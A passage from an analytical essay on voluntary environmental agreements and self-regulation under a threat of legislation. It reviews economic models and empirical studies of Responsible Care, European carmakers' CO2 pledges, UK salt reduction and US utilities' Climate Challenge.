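Congress is open to lobbying. The legislator who matters cares partly about public welfare and partly about campaign contributions, so the polluter can pay for a weaker law than the public interest requires. The polluter then has two costs if a law comes, the cost of obeying it and the cost of the lobbying. Because the punishment arrives later, the polluter also discounts it. It keeps its promise only if

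cost of keeping the promise ≤ δ × (cost of obeying the law + cost of lobbying)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how heavily future costs weigh with the polluter today. A patient firm has a δ close to 1.

Suppose obeying the law would cost a firm 70 and lobbying over it would cost another 30. The firm would accept a binding agreement costing up to 100. Such an agreement can be stricter than the law because it spares the firm the expense of lobbying. If the agreement is not binding, the firm will keep a promise costing up to 90 when δ is 0.9, which is still more than the cost of obeying the law, but only up to 60 when δ is 0.6. An impatient firm may even sign an agreement it has no intention of keeping, because signing delays the law.

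When lobbying leads a legislature to pass a weak law, a voluntary agreement looks better by comparison, but the law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement. In the published version of *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, Glachant (2007) concluded that unenforceable agreements can serve society better than legislation if lobbying is very effective and neither the polluter nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. In his 2004 draft, when Congress was very responsive to lobbying, agreements did better than legislation if the polluter discounted the future at a high rate. Because the ranking changed so much between drafts, it is probably sensitive to the details of the model, and it would be unwise to base policy on it.

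The compliance condition is a more robust result, and it matters more when pressure relaxes. A firm signs because of the threat it faces that day, but it complies because of the threat it expects to face later, each time keeping the promise costs money. Glachant assumes that the regulator will certainly go to Congress after a breach. If the firm thinks there is only a 50% chance of this, the most it will pay to keep its word falls from 90 to 45, even if it signed in good faith.

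A government can reduce this uncertainty by settling the punishment in advance. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, studied farm run-off, which is hard to regulate because nobody can easily trace the pollution in a river to a particular field. In their model, farmers choose their own methods, but if the water fails to meet a set goal, the government imposes a tax based on the overall level of pollution. The farmers therefore know what will happen if they miss the goal, whereas a chemical company in 1990 could not be as sure what a future parliament would do about safety.

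### Beliefs that nobody can observe

All of these models depend on how likely firms think a law is, which outsiders can rarely observe. The ten firms cared about the gap between a 0.6 chance of a law without the code and a 0.2 chance with it. If they adopt the code, nobody finds out whether 0.6 was right. If the bill then fails, an observer cannot tell whether the code stopped it or it would have failed anyway.

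The theory can easily become circular. If firms spend heavily on a code, someone can say that the threat must have been credible, and if they spend little, that it must have been weak. That explanation would fit every case. To test the theory, a researcher has to measure the threat without looking at how the firms behaved, for instance by recording bills introduced, committee votes, or what companies told investors about coming regulation. Each of these is a rough guide to what managers believed.

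The chance of a law also depends on what firms do. In a later model by Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, a firm improves its conduct in advance to give the regulator less reason to press for legislation. Whether society gains from this depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. The firm's good behaviour also weakens the threat that prompted it. This complicates comparisons of threats and performance over time, since a fall in the threat may be a result of good performance.

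Firms could also lobby against the bill and do nothing else, an option the ten-firm example left out. If a campaign costing each firm 15 would cut the chance of a law from 0.6 to 0.2, it would lower the risk as much as the code does at half the price. A threat therefore gives firms a reason to make the law less likely, but not necessarily by behaving well.

### The European container that a threat helped to kill

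Despite these difficulties, the idea that threats help has wide support. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of the field, cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. But Meyer (2012), in *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, describes a case in which a threat the industry took seriously seems to have had the opposite effect.

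The case concerns the boxes used to carry freight in Europe. The standard international shipping container wastes space because it fits badly with the wooden pallets that European factories and warehouses use. Hauliers, railways and shipping lines had each developed boxes to suit their own needs, and most of these were incompatible, so workers often had to move goods from one box to another when freight switched from road to rail or crossed a border.

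In the mid-1990s, firms that specialised in combining road and rail transport tried to fix this in a technical committee of CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, a private body in which industry writes technical standards. By May 1997 they had provisionally agreed on a long and a short container. The new design could hold up to 33 pallets, against 25 in the comparable international container, and cranes could lift and stack it. Meyer thinks that every branch of the industry would have gained in the long run, although some would have had to pay to adapt.

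The European Commission also wanted a common standard, and in 2003 it tried to speed things up by proposing to recognise the committee's design as an official European standard. Firms would still have been free to ignore it, but the Commission hinted that more legislation might follow to reward those who adopted the design or penalise those who didn't. It never gave details. Rumours spread that governments would offer tax breaks for the new container, or would ban the old ones after a few years. Firms took the hint seriously because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing laws on the industry.

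When it seemed that the standard might become compulsory, companies that had never taken part in the committee began to attend. Road hauliers, coastal shipping lines and canal operators had stayed away because taking part was expensive and the standard was voluntary. Now they wanted to change it or stop it. The committee's consensus collapsed, and CEN never held a vote. The usual theory predicts the opposite response, with companies hurrying to finish the standard and adopt it.

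Opponents also lobbied politicians, which was cheaper than sending engineers to committee meetings. The European Barge Union pointed out that the new container was wider than the old one, so many barges could carry only three side by side instead of four. Deep-sea shipping lines persuaded the European Parliament to make the container narrower so that it would fit into their ships. But the container had been designed to carry pallets, and the narrower version could not have carried them properly. The Commission restored the original width in 2004.

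Meanwhile hauliers and deep-sea shippers had persuaded the Council of Ministers to drop the proposal from its agenda after a single round of discussion. After new commissioners took office and reorganised the transport department, officials who preferred to leave the choice of transport to the market prevailed, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008. It had also decided to permit a longer, 45-foot container, which made the committee's design uncompetitive.

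### Why it backfired

One lesson Meyer draws is that not all firms want to avoid regulation. The road-and-rail companies may have welcomed a law that forced everyone to use their container, while the barge operators dreaded it. Real competitors often have such conflicting interests, which could not arise among the ten identical firms in the worked example.

His other lesson is that self-regulation tends to work when a small group with similar interests writes the rules and everyone else stays away. A threat raises the stakes, which draws in the others, along with parliaments and ministers who can each block the result. Meyer argues that the features that made the Commission's threat credible, such as its formal control over the standard, also gave opponents more ways to attack it. He concludes that a threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-regulation to succeed, but says this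 is not an argument for leaving industry alone.

The case counts strongly against the claim that a credible threat always helps, but less so against the arithmetic of the ten firms, because the Commission's threat was unusual. A firm normally keeps a voluntary code to avoid a law it would like even less. Here the threatened law would have promoted, and perhaps required, the same container as the voluntary standard. A barge operator would lose as much space by adopting it willingly as by being forced to. Operators gained nothing by cooperating, so it made sense for them to oppose both the standard and the law.

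The standard may also have been in trouble before 2003. Six years had passed since the preliminary agreement, and the companies that would suffer most had taken no part in it. The threat may have exposed an existing conflict. Without the threat, the committee might have finished its standard, only for most of the industry to ignore it. Meyer had 18 interviews and a good record of events, but no comparable industry that the Commission had left alone.

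His argument should apply most strongly where a code favors some firms over others, as a technical standard does. It should apply less where firms broadly agree on what good conduct is but are reluctant to pay for it. The chemical industry was between the two. Its members agreed that tanks shouldn't leak, but the cost of the codes fell so unevenly that a law making them compulsory might have suited the largest companies.

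## Whether members comply when nobody can punish them

The example of the ten firms shows how a code can benefit an industry as a whole while each member gains by ignoring it. In most industries nobody knows how many members ignore their code, because outsiders have no record of their conduct. American chemical plants are an exception, because since 1987 all but the smallest have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care. Researchers can therefore compare the releases of members with those of companies that never joined.

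The programme is also a good test because its American association barely tried to punish anyone. In 1998, a member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had still not expelled any member for breaking the codes by 2000, when King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared the emissions of members and non-members.

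Cheating was hard to define because the codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Emissions data can show whether the programme reduced pollution, but a company could pollute more without clearly breaking a rule.

### Joining for cover and relaxing afterwards

Scholars disagreed about whether a code without penalties could work. Optimists proposed some plausible mechanisms. A chief executive whose company lags behind will feel embarrassed when others compare their progress at a closed meeting. Staff may come to see the neighbours' safety as part of their job. Companies can also share methods that need no enforcement because they cut waste and save money. The American association held thousands of meetings a year where this could happen, and it considered embarrassment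 its most effective form of pressure.

Pessimists argue that a voluntary programme without inspections attracts poor performers because outsiders cannot tell them from good ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose ferry companies form an association that gives every member a safety badge for its ticket office, and nobody inspects the boats. A company with rusty boats has more to gain from the badge than one with sound boats and a good record, because passengers who see the badge will stop worrying.

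A company may also join in good faith and then neglect its maintenance because membership has reduced the pressure on it, a problem known as moral hazard. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance because, after an accident, a company can argue that it was following accepted practice and was not negligent.

Members of a voluntary programme may have higher emissions than non-members for two reasons, which need to be separated when interpreting the figures. Dirty companies may be more likely to join, which would make members look worse even when the programme does some good. Companies may also relax their efforts after joining, in which case the programme itself is making pollution worse.

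### Who joined

King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and had about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical a plant emitted by how dangerous it is, since total tonnage would have been misleading. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that amount.

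The companies that joined were larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known. The researchers measured how well known each company was by asking business students in New York whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also tended to work in the more polluting branches of the industry, and their plants emitted more than others of similar size in the same branch.

This fits adverse selection, but it does not prove that any company joined to hide its poor performance. Dirty companies may have joined because they had the most to learn from cleaner ones. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, or had fewer workers for the same output, and either would make their plants look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox also found no sign of a spiral in which poor performers join and good ones leave to protect their reputations. The companies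 that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 looked much like the existing members.

### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme helped its members, which started out dirtier, to catch up. Between 1990 and 1996 members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. The gap was small but statistically significant, at about 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation of emissions among similar plants.

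The apparent harm from membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that membership did harm, but are more confident that it did no good.

They also had three years of data from before the programme began, when the future members already belonged to the association, so they could test whether emissions started falling faster after 1990, and whose. The table gives the change in the yearly rate of reduction, in percentage points, derived from their regression results.

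| | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, each compared with itself over time | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with itself over time | +19.3 | +10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members improved no faster after Responsible Care began than before. This fits the company figures but not really the plant figures. In the plant figures, members' improvement also sped up, by about half as much as that of non-members. Companies with many plants weigh more heavily in these figures, so the largest members may have done more than the small ones, much as Gunningham found in Australia.

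It is unclear why non-members sped up so much. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have focused outside attention on the companies that had stayed out. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mostly at companies that had never signed its pledge. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were lagging behind a group that was improving quickly.

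### Separating who joins from what joining does

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of which companies choose to join. They thought King and Lenox's earlier comparison might have been biased against Responsible Care. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, they will improve slowly whether or not they are members, and a simple comparison will wrongly attribute this to the programme. They also distrusted King and Lenox's estimates of plant size, which for most years relied on the change in output that plants reported. A plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

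They looked for something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow now has more reason to join, because it has to pay part of the cost of the programme anyway, and when it joins, all its plants do. The pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana, so if Louisiana plants do better or worse when their owners face such pressure elsewhere, membership is a likely reason.

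This does not work for companies with only one plant. For those, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger relied partly on whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. An earlier member might have joined for the lobbying and publicity, before membership came with environmental codes.

Both methods have weaknesses. Dow's engineers might apply lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, which would make the programme look better than it was. A company that wanted a lobbyist in 1988 might have handled pollution differently from other companies. The statistical checks found no such problem, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

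The final results, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

An earlier draft, based on 2,735 plants, estimated a much smaller increase in air pollution per employee, about 5 per cent, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. An estimate that changes this much between versions is a weak measure of the damage. In both versions, though, joining did not noticeably reduce pollution.

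The draft also helps to separate two explanations for members' poor performance: the kind of company that joined and moral hazard. Members' plants appeared to pollute about a quarter more per employee than comparable plants before any correction for the kind of company that joined. The correction removed most of that gap, which suggests that it came largely from who joined. The larger 2013 estimate means that moral hazard could explain more of the poor performance.

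In the draft, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000 and by only 2.6 per cent elsewhere, which seems to favour the programme. But a few very dirty plants can dominate such an average, and members' plants had started out much dirtier, so it is a poor guide to the typical plant. The apparent advantage may still be partly real, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that the programme did relatively better at dirtier plants. They suggest that these plants learned from other members, while cleaner ones used the programme as a substitute for further effort.

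They also tested Dawson and Segerson's prediction that some firms would cut pollution even if others free-rode. They found a statistically reliable reduction at only about 1 per cent of participating plants. The estimates imply that if all 884 plants outside the programme in 1999 had joined and behaved like members, 377 would have polluted more per employee and 17 would have polluted less, while the direction of the effect was unclear for the rest.

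These results cover only pollution, but Responsible Care also had other aims. Since Bhopal was an accident, managers may have concentrated on preventing leaks and explosions, and routine emissions figures would not reflect that work. If non-members copied what members learned, comparing the two groups would also understate the program's benefit.

### When outsiders began to check

The American association eventually required members to be certified by an outside body. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the requirement to 2002, but later researchers date it to 2005, probably because members had time to comply. The American Chemistry Council now advertises the audits in its *Responsible Care Overview* with the line "Don't just take our word for it".

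In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic examined whether certification made accidents rarer or less severe. They used records from 1996 to 2010 for 1,136 plants, some belonging to members and some not. They measured how accidents changed at members' plants after 2005 and subtracted the change at other plants over the same years to remove industry-wide changes. They found no statistically significant average effect.

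This suggests that the lack of an inspector was not the whole problem. But serious accidents are rare, so even a useful reform might not show up in five or six years of records.

### Promises made with an inspector nearby

Responsible Care's members were all policed in much the same way, so we can learn little from the program about which kinds of pressure make companies keep their commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied a setting where the pressure varied more, American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the facilities that had committed to self-regulation complied better afterwards.

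Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored both them and their competitors. This is consistent with firms facing an assurance problem, because each manager knows that inspectors also visit competitors.

Facilities followed through on their commitment less often when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel interpret their findings in terms of normative motivation, a firm's sense that it ought to comply. On that view, a manager who promises under threat may see the promise as a concession to the regulator and do as little as possible to honour it.

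Adverse selection could also explain this result, even if the threat weakened nobody's sense of duty. A firm that volunteers when nobody is threatening it probably meant to improve anyway, whereas a threat also draws promises from firms that only want the regulator to go away. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore seems to work worst for the firms that most need to change, and they conclude that it cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

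The idea that a stronger threat of regulation always produces better conduct does not fit this evidence very well. It better explains who joins, since large, well-known and heavily polluting companies had a lot to lose from new laws. But that did not necessarily give them a reason to spend money once they had joined.

Glachant's model, in which compliance depends on what a firm expects to happen later, fits the evidence more easily. Regular inspection keeps firms expecting consequences if they don't comply. When a threat disappears as soon as firms sign, they lose that expectation, so the threat may lead them to make more promises but keep a smaller share of them.

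If regulators go easier on companies that join a voluntary programme, membership could even remove the surveillance that makes companies keep their promises. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as one possible reason for the higher pollution they found, but did not test it.

However, Short and Toffel studied threats to enforce an existing law, not the shadow of hierarchy. A manager might resent a regulator's threat of enforcement and still take a proposed law seriously.

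### Weak from the start

These studies show that members performed poorly in a programme without real sanctions, but none shows that their performance fell because a threat receded. It could have been poor from the programme's first day.

The draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also gives separate estimates of the programme's effect for each three-year period, which allow a rough check on this. Members' plants polluted about 9 per cent more per employee than equivalent plants in 1990–92, 5 per cent more in 1993–95, 2 per cent more in 1996–98 and 9 per cent more in 1999–2001. If fear of new law had kept members in line after Bhopal and then faded, as Gunningham's interviewees remembered, the earliest years should have been the best, but they were as bad as any. The margins of error are wide enough that the differences between periods may mean nothing, but the estimates show no sign of a good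 period followed by a decline.

Comparing members with non-members is also a poor way to detect the effect of a legislative threat. A new law on chemical plants would bind members and non-members alike, so fear of it might make both groups cleaner, and the comparison would not show this shared improvement. King and Lenox's data are consistent with this possibility, since non-members cut their emissions much faster after 1990 than before. The prospect of stricter law could have been one reason, but so could laws already passed, or embarrassment at having their emissions made public for the first time.

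## Why the threat fades and what firms then do

Records that start before a threat recedes and continue afterwards can help show how firms respond. They exist for European carmakers, British food companies and, less neatly, American electricity companies. Comparing members of Responsible Care with non-members can't show the effect of a fading threat, because it fades for both. It also helps to know why the threat receded, because a change caused by an election is easier to date than one caused by the public forgetting an accident.

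### How a threat recedes

The threat of regulation can fade because it has succeeded in getting firms to make a promise. Once a government has the promise it wanted, it usually stops working on the law, even though the prospect of that law gave firms their reason to keep the promise. Both sides can be open about this bargain. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, give the example of Germany's main industry associations, which agreed in 1995 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from their 1990 level by 2005. In return, the government signalled that it would not introduce an energy tax.

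When a government drops a planned tax in return for an industry's promise, it weakens the industry's reason to keep that promise. The government can return to the tax if the industry fails, but someone first has to notice the failure, and ministers then have to find parliamentary time and a majority for a fight they thought they had avoided. The incentive should therefore weaken much less under an agreement with public figures every year and a bill already in draft than under one with a ten-year target and no reports.

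Elections also change the threat of regulation. According to *From government towards governance?* (Wurzel, Zito and Jordan, 2013), most German environmental agreements were attempts by companies to head off a law, and the threat of one depended partly on who governed. The Social Democrats and Greens tended to favour regulation, while the Christian Democrats, and especially the liberal Free Democrats, had more faith in voluntary agreements. Ministries were also divided. Environment officials generally wanted laws, economics officials generally wanted agreements, and the two groups often saw each other as "natural enemies". A shift of influence between ministries might therefore help a company as much as an election.

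The British government that took office in 2010 weakened the threat for every industry at once. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), a report by the RSPB, a bird-conservation charity, describes the new rules. Ministers could regulate only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary codes would not achieve their aim. From 2013, a department that imposed new costs on business also had to remove rules that cost business twice as much. Michael Fallon, a member of parliament, said that year, "It is now much harder for ministers to regulate!" The election and the government's effort to revive growth after a financial crisis both made new regulation less likely.

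Gunningham's interviewees described something similar in the chemical industry, where memories of the Bhopal disaster faded just as a recession came to dominate the political agenda. Public attention is probably the least predictable of these causes, because another explosion could restore it within a day, whereas the British rules would have slowed ministers down even after a disaster.

A regulator can also lose the ability to carry out its threat, even if nobody decides to weaken it. Héritier and Eckert (2008) observe in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that politicians in technically complex fields rely on private companies because the companies know more. An agency that leaves the technical work to industry for ten years has little reason to keep the engineers who could draft a law or recognise a weak target.

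That is plausible, but direct evidence is scarce. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that the share of environmental officials in each American state's workforce did not predict which electricity companies joined a voluntary climate programme. They suspected the measure counted the wrong people, such as staff who maintain parks.

### Plastics and paper once the threat had worked

Héritier and Eckert studied the European PVC and paper industries, which avoided legislation by promising to regulate themselves. After that, they faced only a weak threat of legislation if they broke their promises.

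The European Commission's internal division probably made it hard to keep up the pressure, because its environment department would have had to reopen a question that its enterprise department was content to leave settled. The Commission was also in the awkward position of relying on the industries it supervised for the technical knowledge to judge whether they were making reasonable progress.

Héritier and Eckert attribute the paper scheme's better results to market incentives. Waste paper is a raw material that mills may want anyway, so a mill might not save money by recycling less than it promised. Old PVC comes out of demolished buildings as pipes, cables and window frames, often mixed with other materials. Reclaiming it can cost more than making new plastic, so a PVC maker would save money by recycling less.

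The paper industry therefore kept up its performance without much threat of regulation, but the agreement deserves little of the credit if the mills would have recycled more paper anyway. A government that copied the agreement for an industry without the same incentive would probably get results closer to those of the plastics scheme.

### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than the 1995 average of 186 grams. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The members of the three associations sold about 90 per cent of the European Union's new cars (DieselNet, *EU: Cars: Greenhouse Gas Emissions*). They made these promises in order to avoid European legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under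 pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), a news report from a professional body for environmental managers.

Each association had to meet its target collectively. The ICCT, a clean transport research organisation, points out that nothing in the commitment bound carmakers to divide the work in a particular way. A maker of heavy, powerful cars could leave the work to makers of small ones and still benefit if Brussels held back from regulating. The ferry companies faced the same temptation to free ride.

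The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results for each association's new cars, in grams per kilometre.

| | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
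| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

European carmakers cut the average CO2 emissions of their new cars by about 2 grams per kilometre a year until 2004. To reach the target of 140 grams by 2008, they then had to cut more than 5 grams a year, but they cut only 1 gram in total over the next two years. In February 2007 the Commission set out a new strategy based on legislation. The average fell by 2.7 grams that year and 4.7 in 2008, which still left it 12 grams above the target, and by another 7.2 in 2009.

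The Union adopted the law in April 2009, setting a limit of 130 grams and a further target of 95 grams from 2020. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, the limit applied to 65 per cent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. A manufacturer could no longer rely as much on its competitors' small cars.

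The voluntary target stayed at 140 grams throughout, so the industry backslid by failing to meet it rather than by weakening it. This non-compliance was unusual because no individual company had a target of its own to break.

The carmakers' behaviour seems to fit the theory well, except for its timing. They made a promise under threat, slackened once it had held off a law, and sped up when a law became a prospect again. But the European makers' worst years were 2005 and 2006, even though IEMA reported in June 2005 that pressure for further cuts was already growing, especially from Berlin.

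One possible explanation is that a new model takes several years to develop, so the cars on sale in 2005 would reflect decisions made around 2000, when the agreement was new and a law seemed remote. But this delay also weakens the theory, because it makes it hard to attribute much of the improvement in 2008 to an announcement in 2007.

Some changes are quicker because a company can sell a fuel-saving version of an existing car, as Volkswagen did with its BlueMotion models and Ford with its Econetic ones. In *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), Transport & Environment, a campaign group that wanted the law, attributes this technology partly to the impending regulation, but also to record oil prices and new taxes on cars based on their carbon dioxide emissions. Either the prices or the taxes could have had the same effect without the law. According to the European Commission, the financial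 crisis also changed what people bought. Several governments were also paying drivers to scrap old cars, and the design of those schemes may have lowered average emissions further.

Another explanation for the slow years is that engineers had used up the easy gains. I doubt

 that this was the main reason, because 65 per cent of the new cars registered in 2009 were already below 130 grams, so the necessary technology cannot have been far away in 2005. It may have become worth buying only when fuel prices rose, however. Governments had also been working against their own target. About half of all new cars were company cars, and the European Commission cites a study which estimated that tax incentives for larger company cars and for fuel raised emissions from car transport by 4 to 8 per cent.

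The Japanese and Korean makers did better under the same threat. Between 2000 and 2006, each group cut its average by about twice as much as the Europeans did. In 2005 and 2006, the Japanese makers cut theirs by more than 8 grams while the Europeans made almost no progress. Both groups had started from higher averages, which left them more room to improve, and much of their final progress came during the economic crisis. Even so, both finished within 3 grams of the target. The threat of a European law cannot by itself explain why some carmakers kept improving while others stalled.

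### Less salt, more slowly

British food companies began cutting salt under a voluntary programme that the Food Standards Agency monitored unusually closely. In 2003 the agency set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, it consulted the industry and then published targets for 85 types of food in 2006. It tracked the salt in products through a databank and measured people's salt intake with urine tests. Between 2004 and 2011 companies cut the salt in breakfast cereals by 57 per cent and in sweet biscuits by 25 per cent.

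In 2011 the new government's Public Health Responsibility Deal replaced this arrangement in England. It was also voluntary but gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor their own targets. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) compared the trend in salt intake before and after the change, using urine collected over 24 hours.

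Between 2003 and 2010, daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year for men and 0.12 grams for women. After the change, the annual fall slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 grams for women, and both differences were statistically significant. The estimate for the earlier period looks fairly solid, because *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) found a similar fall of 0.175 grams a year between 2003 and 2007 with a simpler urine test.

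If men's salt intake had kept falling at the old rate, after seven years it would have been about 0.6 grams a day lower than on the new trend. Laverty and colleagues modelled the effects of such differences on the population's health and estimated that the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018.

These estimates assume that the old trend would have continued. One specialist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that salt reduction had stalled because many people find unsalted food unpalatable and because salt helps to preserve food. The specialist also doubted salt's link with stomach cancer. If companies made the easiest cuts first, intake would have fallen more slowly after 2011 under any programme.

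The statistical method only partly resolves this. It fits one straight line to the years before 2011 and another to the years after, then tests for a change in slope. A sudden break in 2011 would produce such a change, but so would a gradual slowdown over the whole period. Laverty and colleagues also compare England only with its own past, not with a country that kept its old programme, so they cannot rule out the effects of other changes around the same time.

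Even if the Responsibility Deal did cause the slowdown, a weaker threat of legislation may not have been the reason. Laverty and colleagues blame the lack of robust and independent target setting, monitoring and enforcement. The government told its departments to avoid regulation at almost the same time as it loosened supervision of the salt programme, and either change could have caused the slowdown. A cleaner test would be a case where a government made legislation less likely but kept checking the targets as carefully as before.

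The outcome was also milder than the word "backsliding" suggests. The programme's rules were diluted, but salt intake kept falling, and companies generally did not put back the salt they had removed. A new recipe is a little like a treatment plant because the company has already paid to develop it. Customers have also got used to the taste, so the company has little to gain from reversing the change. The weaker programme mostly meant that England missed out on further cuts that companies had not yet made.

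NutraIngredients' *Failure of industry-led salt reduction policy led to increased CVD deaths* (2019), a trade press report, noted that the last set of targets had expired at the end of 2017 and that the country had no active salt reduction strategy. If a code has an expiry date and the government doesn't renew it, firms are freed from it without having to leave or break it. Several other European countries, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, had by then set compulsory limits on the salt in bread.

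### Utilities that joined early and late

American electricity companies had good reason to expect regulation in 1993. President Clinton had just committed the country to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration was looking into tradable emissions permits. Power generation produced about 40 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. The industry responded with Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement with the Department of Energy. The department's website said that an effective voluntary effort might "negate the need for legislation or regulation".

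Each company chose its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department reviewed the reports but penalised nobody, and companies could leave at any time. By 2000 the programme had 124 agreements, and their signatories produced about 60 per cent of the industry's carbon emissions.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 did not join. The early joiners faced a greater threat of regulation. Members of Congress from their states voted for environmental measures more often, and the companies spent more on cases before regulators. They were also more prominent in their local markets and more likely to belong to the trade association, and they had already invested more in controlling air pollution.

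Compared with the companies that never joined, the late joiners faced no more political pressure and had invested less in pollution controls. Some may have joined to avoid embarrassment. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put the utility Virginia Power on its list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the utility had not joined.

Between 1996 and 2000 the early joiners emitted significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than comparable companies outside the programme, but the late joiners did not. Taken together, participants did no better than non-participants. An earlier study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, which covered fewer companies and the programme's first two years, also found no significant difference.

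The finding that early joiners did better than late ones is more credible than the estimated size of their advantage, which is hard to believe. The estimate implies that an average utility that joined early would have cut its emissions per unit from 0.69 to 0.204 tons by 2000, a fall of 70 per cent. A company could hardly do that in four years without replacing most of its power stations. Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe the effect as a reduction of 14.1 per cent, which matches their estimate only as a yearly average over five years. They also modelled the level of each company's emissions rather than the change from its starting point, so some of the gap may have existed before the programme began.

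The late joiners' behaviour fits the idea that a programme's success undermines it. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had committed to almost half of the cuts that the United States had pledged at an international summit in 1992. A company that joined after this could reasonably think that the programme would succeed without its help. It got credit for taking part, and its own inaction was unlikely to lead to a law. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call this symbolic cooperation. These companies joined the programme but were free riding on the other participants, and their performance did not decline from an earlier standard because they had never improved much.

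The early joiners are a more interesting test of what happens when a threat fades. Republicans had won both houses of Congress in November 1994, so a national climate law had probably become much less likely before anyone signed at the ceremony. If the early joiners did cut their emissions over the next five years, they did so under little national threat. Pressure from their own states may have motivated them. The Department of Energy had also suggested that companies might later receive credit for these cuts if compulsory limits arrived, which gave them a reason to act even if a law was distant. But the study does not track the threat from year to year, so these explanations are guesses.

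The same data can help test Töller's argument that firms regulate themselves because of social pressure, not fear of law. Membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, did not predict whether a state's utilities joined the programme, unlike what Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found for toxic releases. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that utilities were trying to prevent regulation more than to please campaigners, who may have distrusted the programme anyway. This favours fear of law as the explanation, but not decisively, because well-known companies, which had the most to lose from bad publicity, were more likely to join early.

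### A count of 161 schemes

Individual cases can mislead, because researchers tend to choose agreements that failed in an interesting way. The RSPB instead used published assessments to score 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious those targets were and how many firms took part. Eighty-two per cent did poorly on at least one measure.

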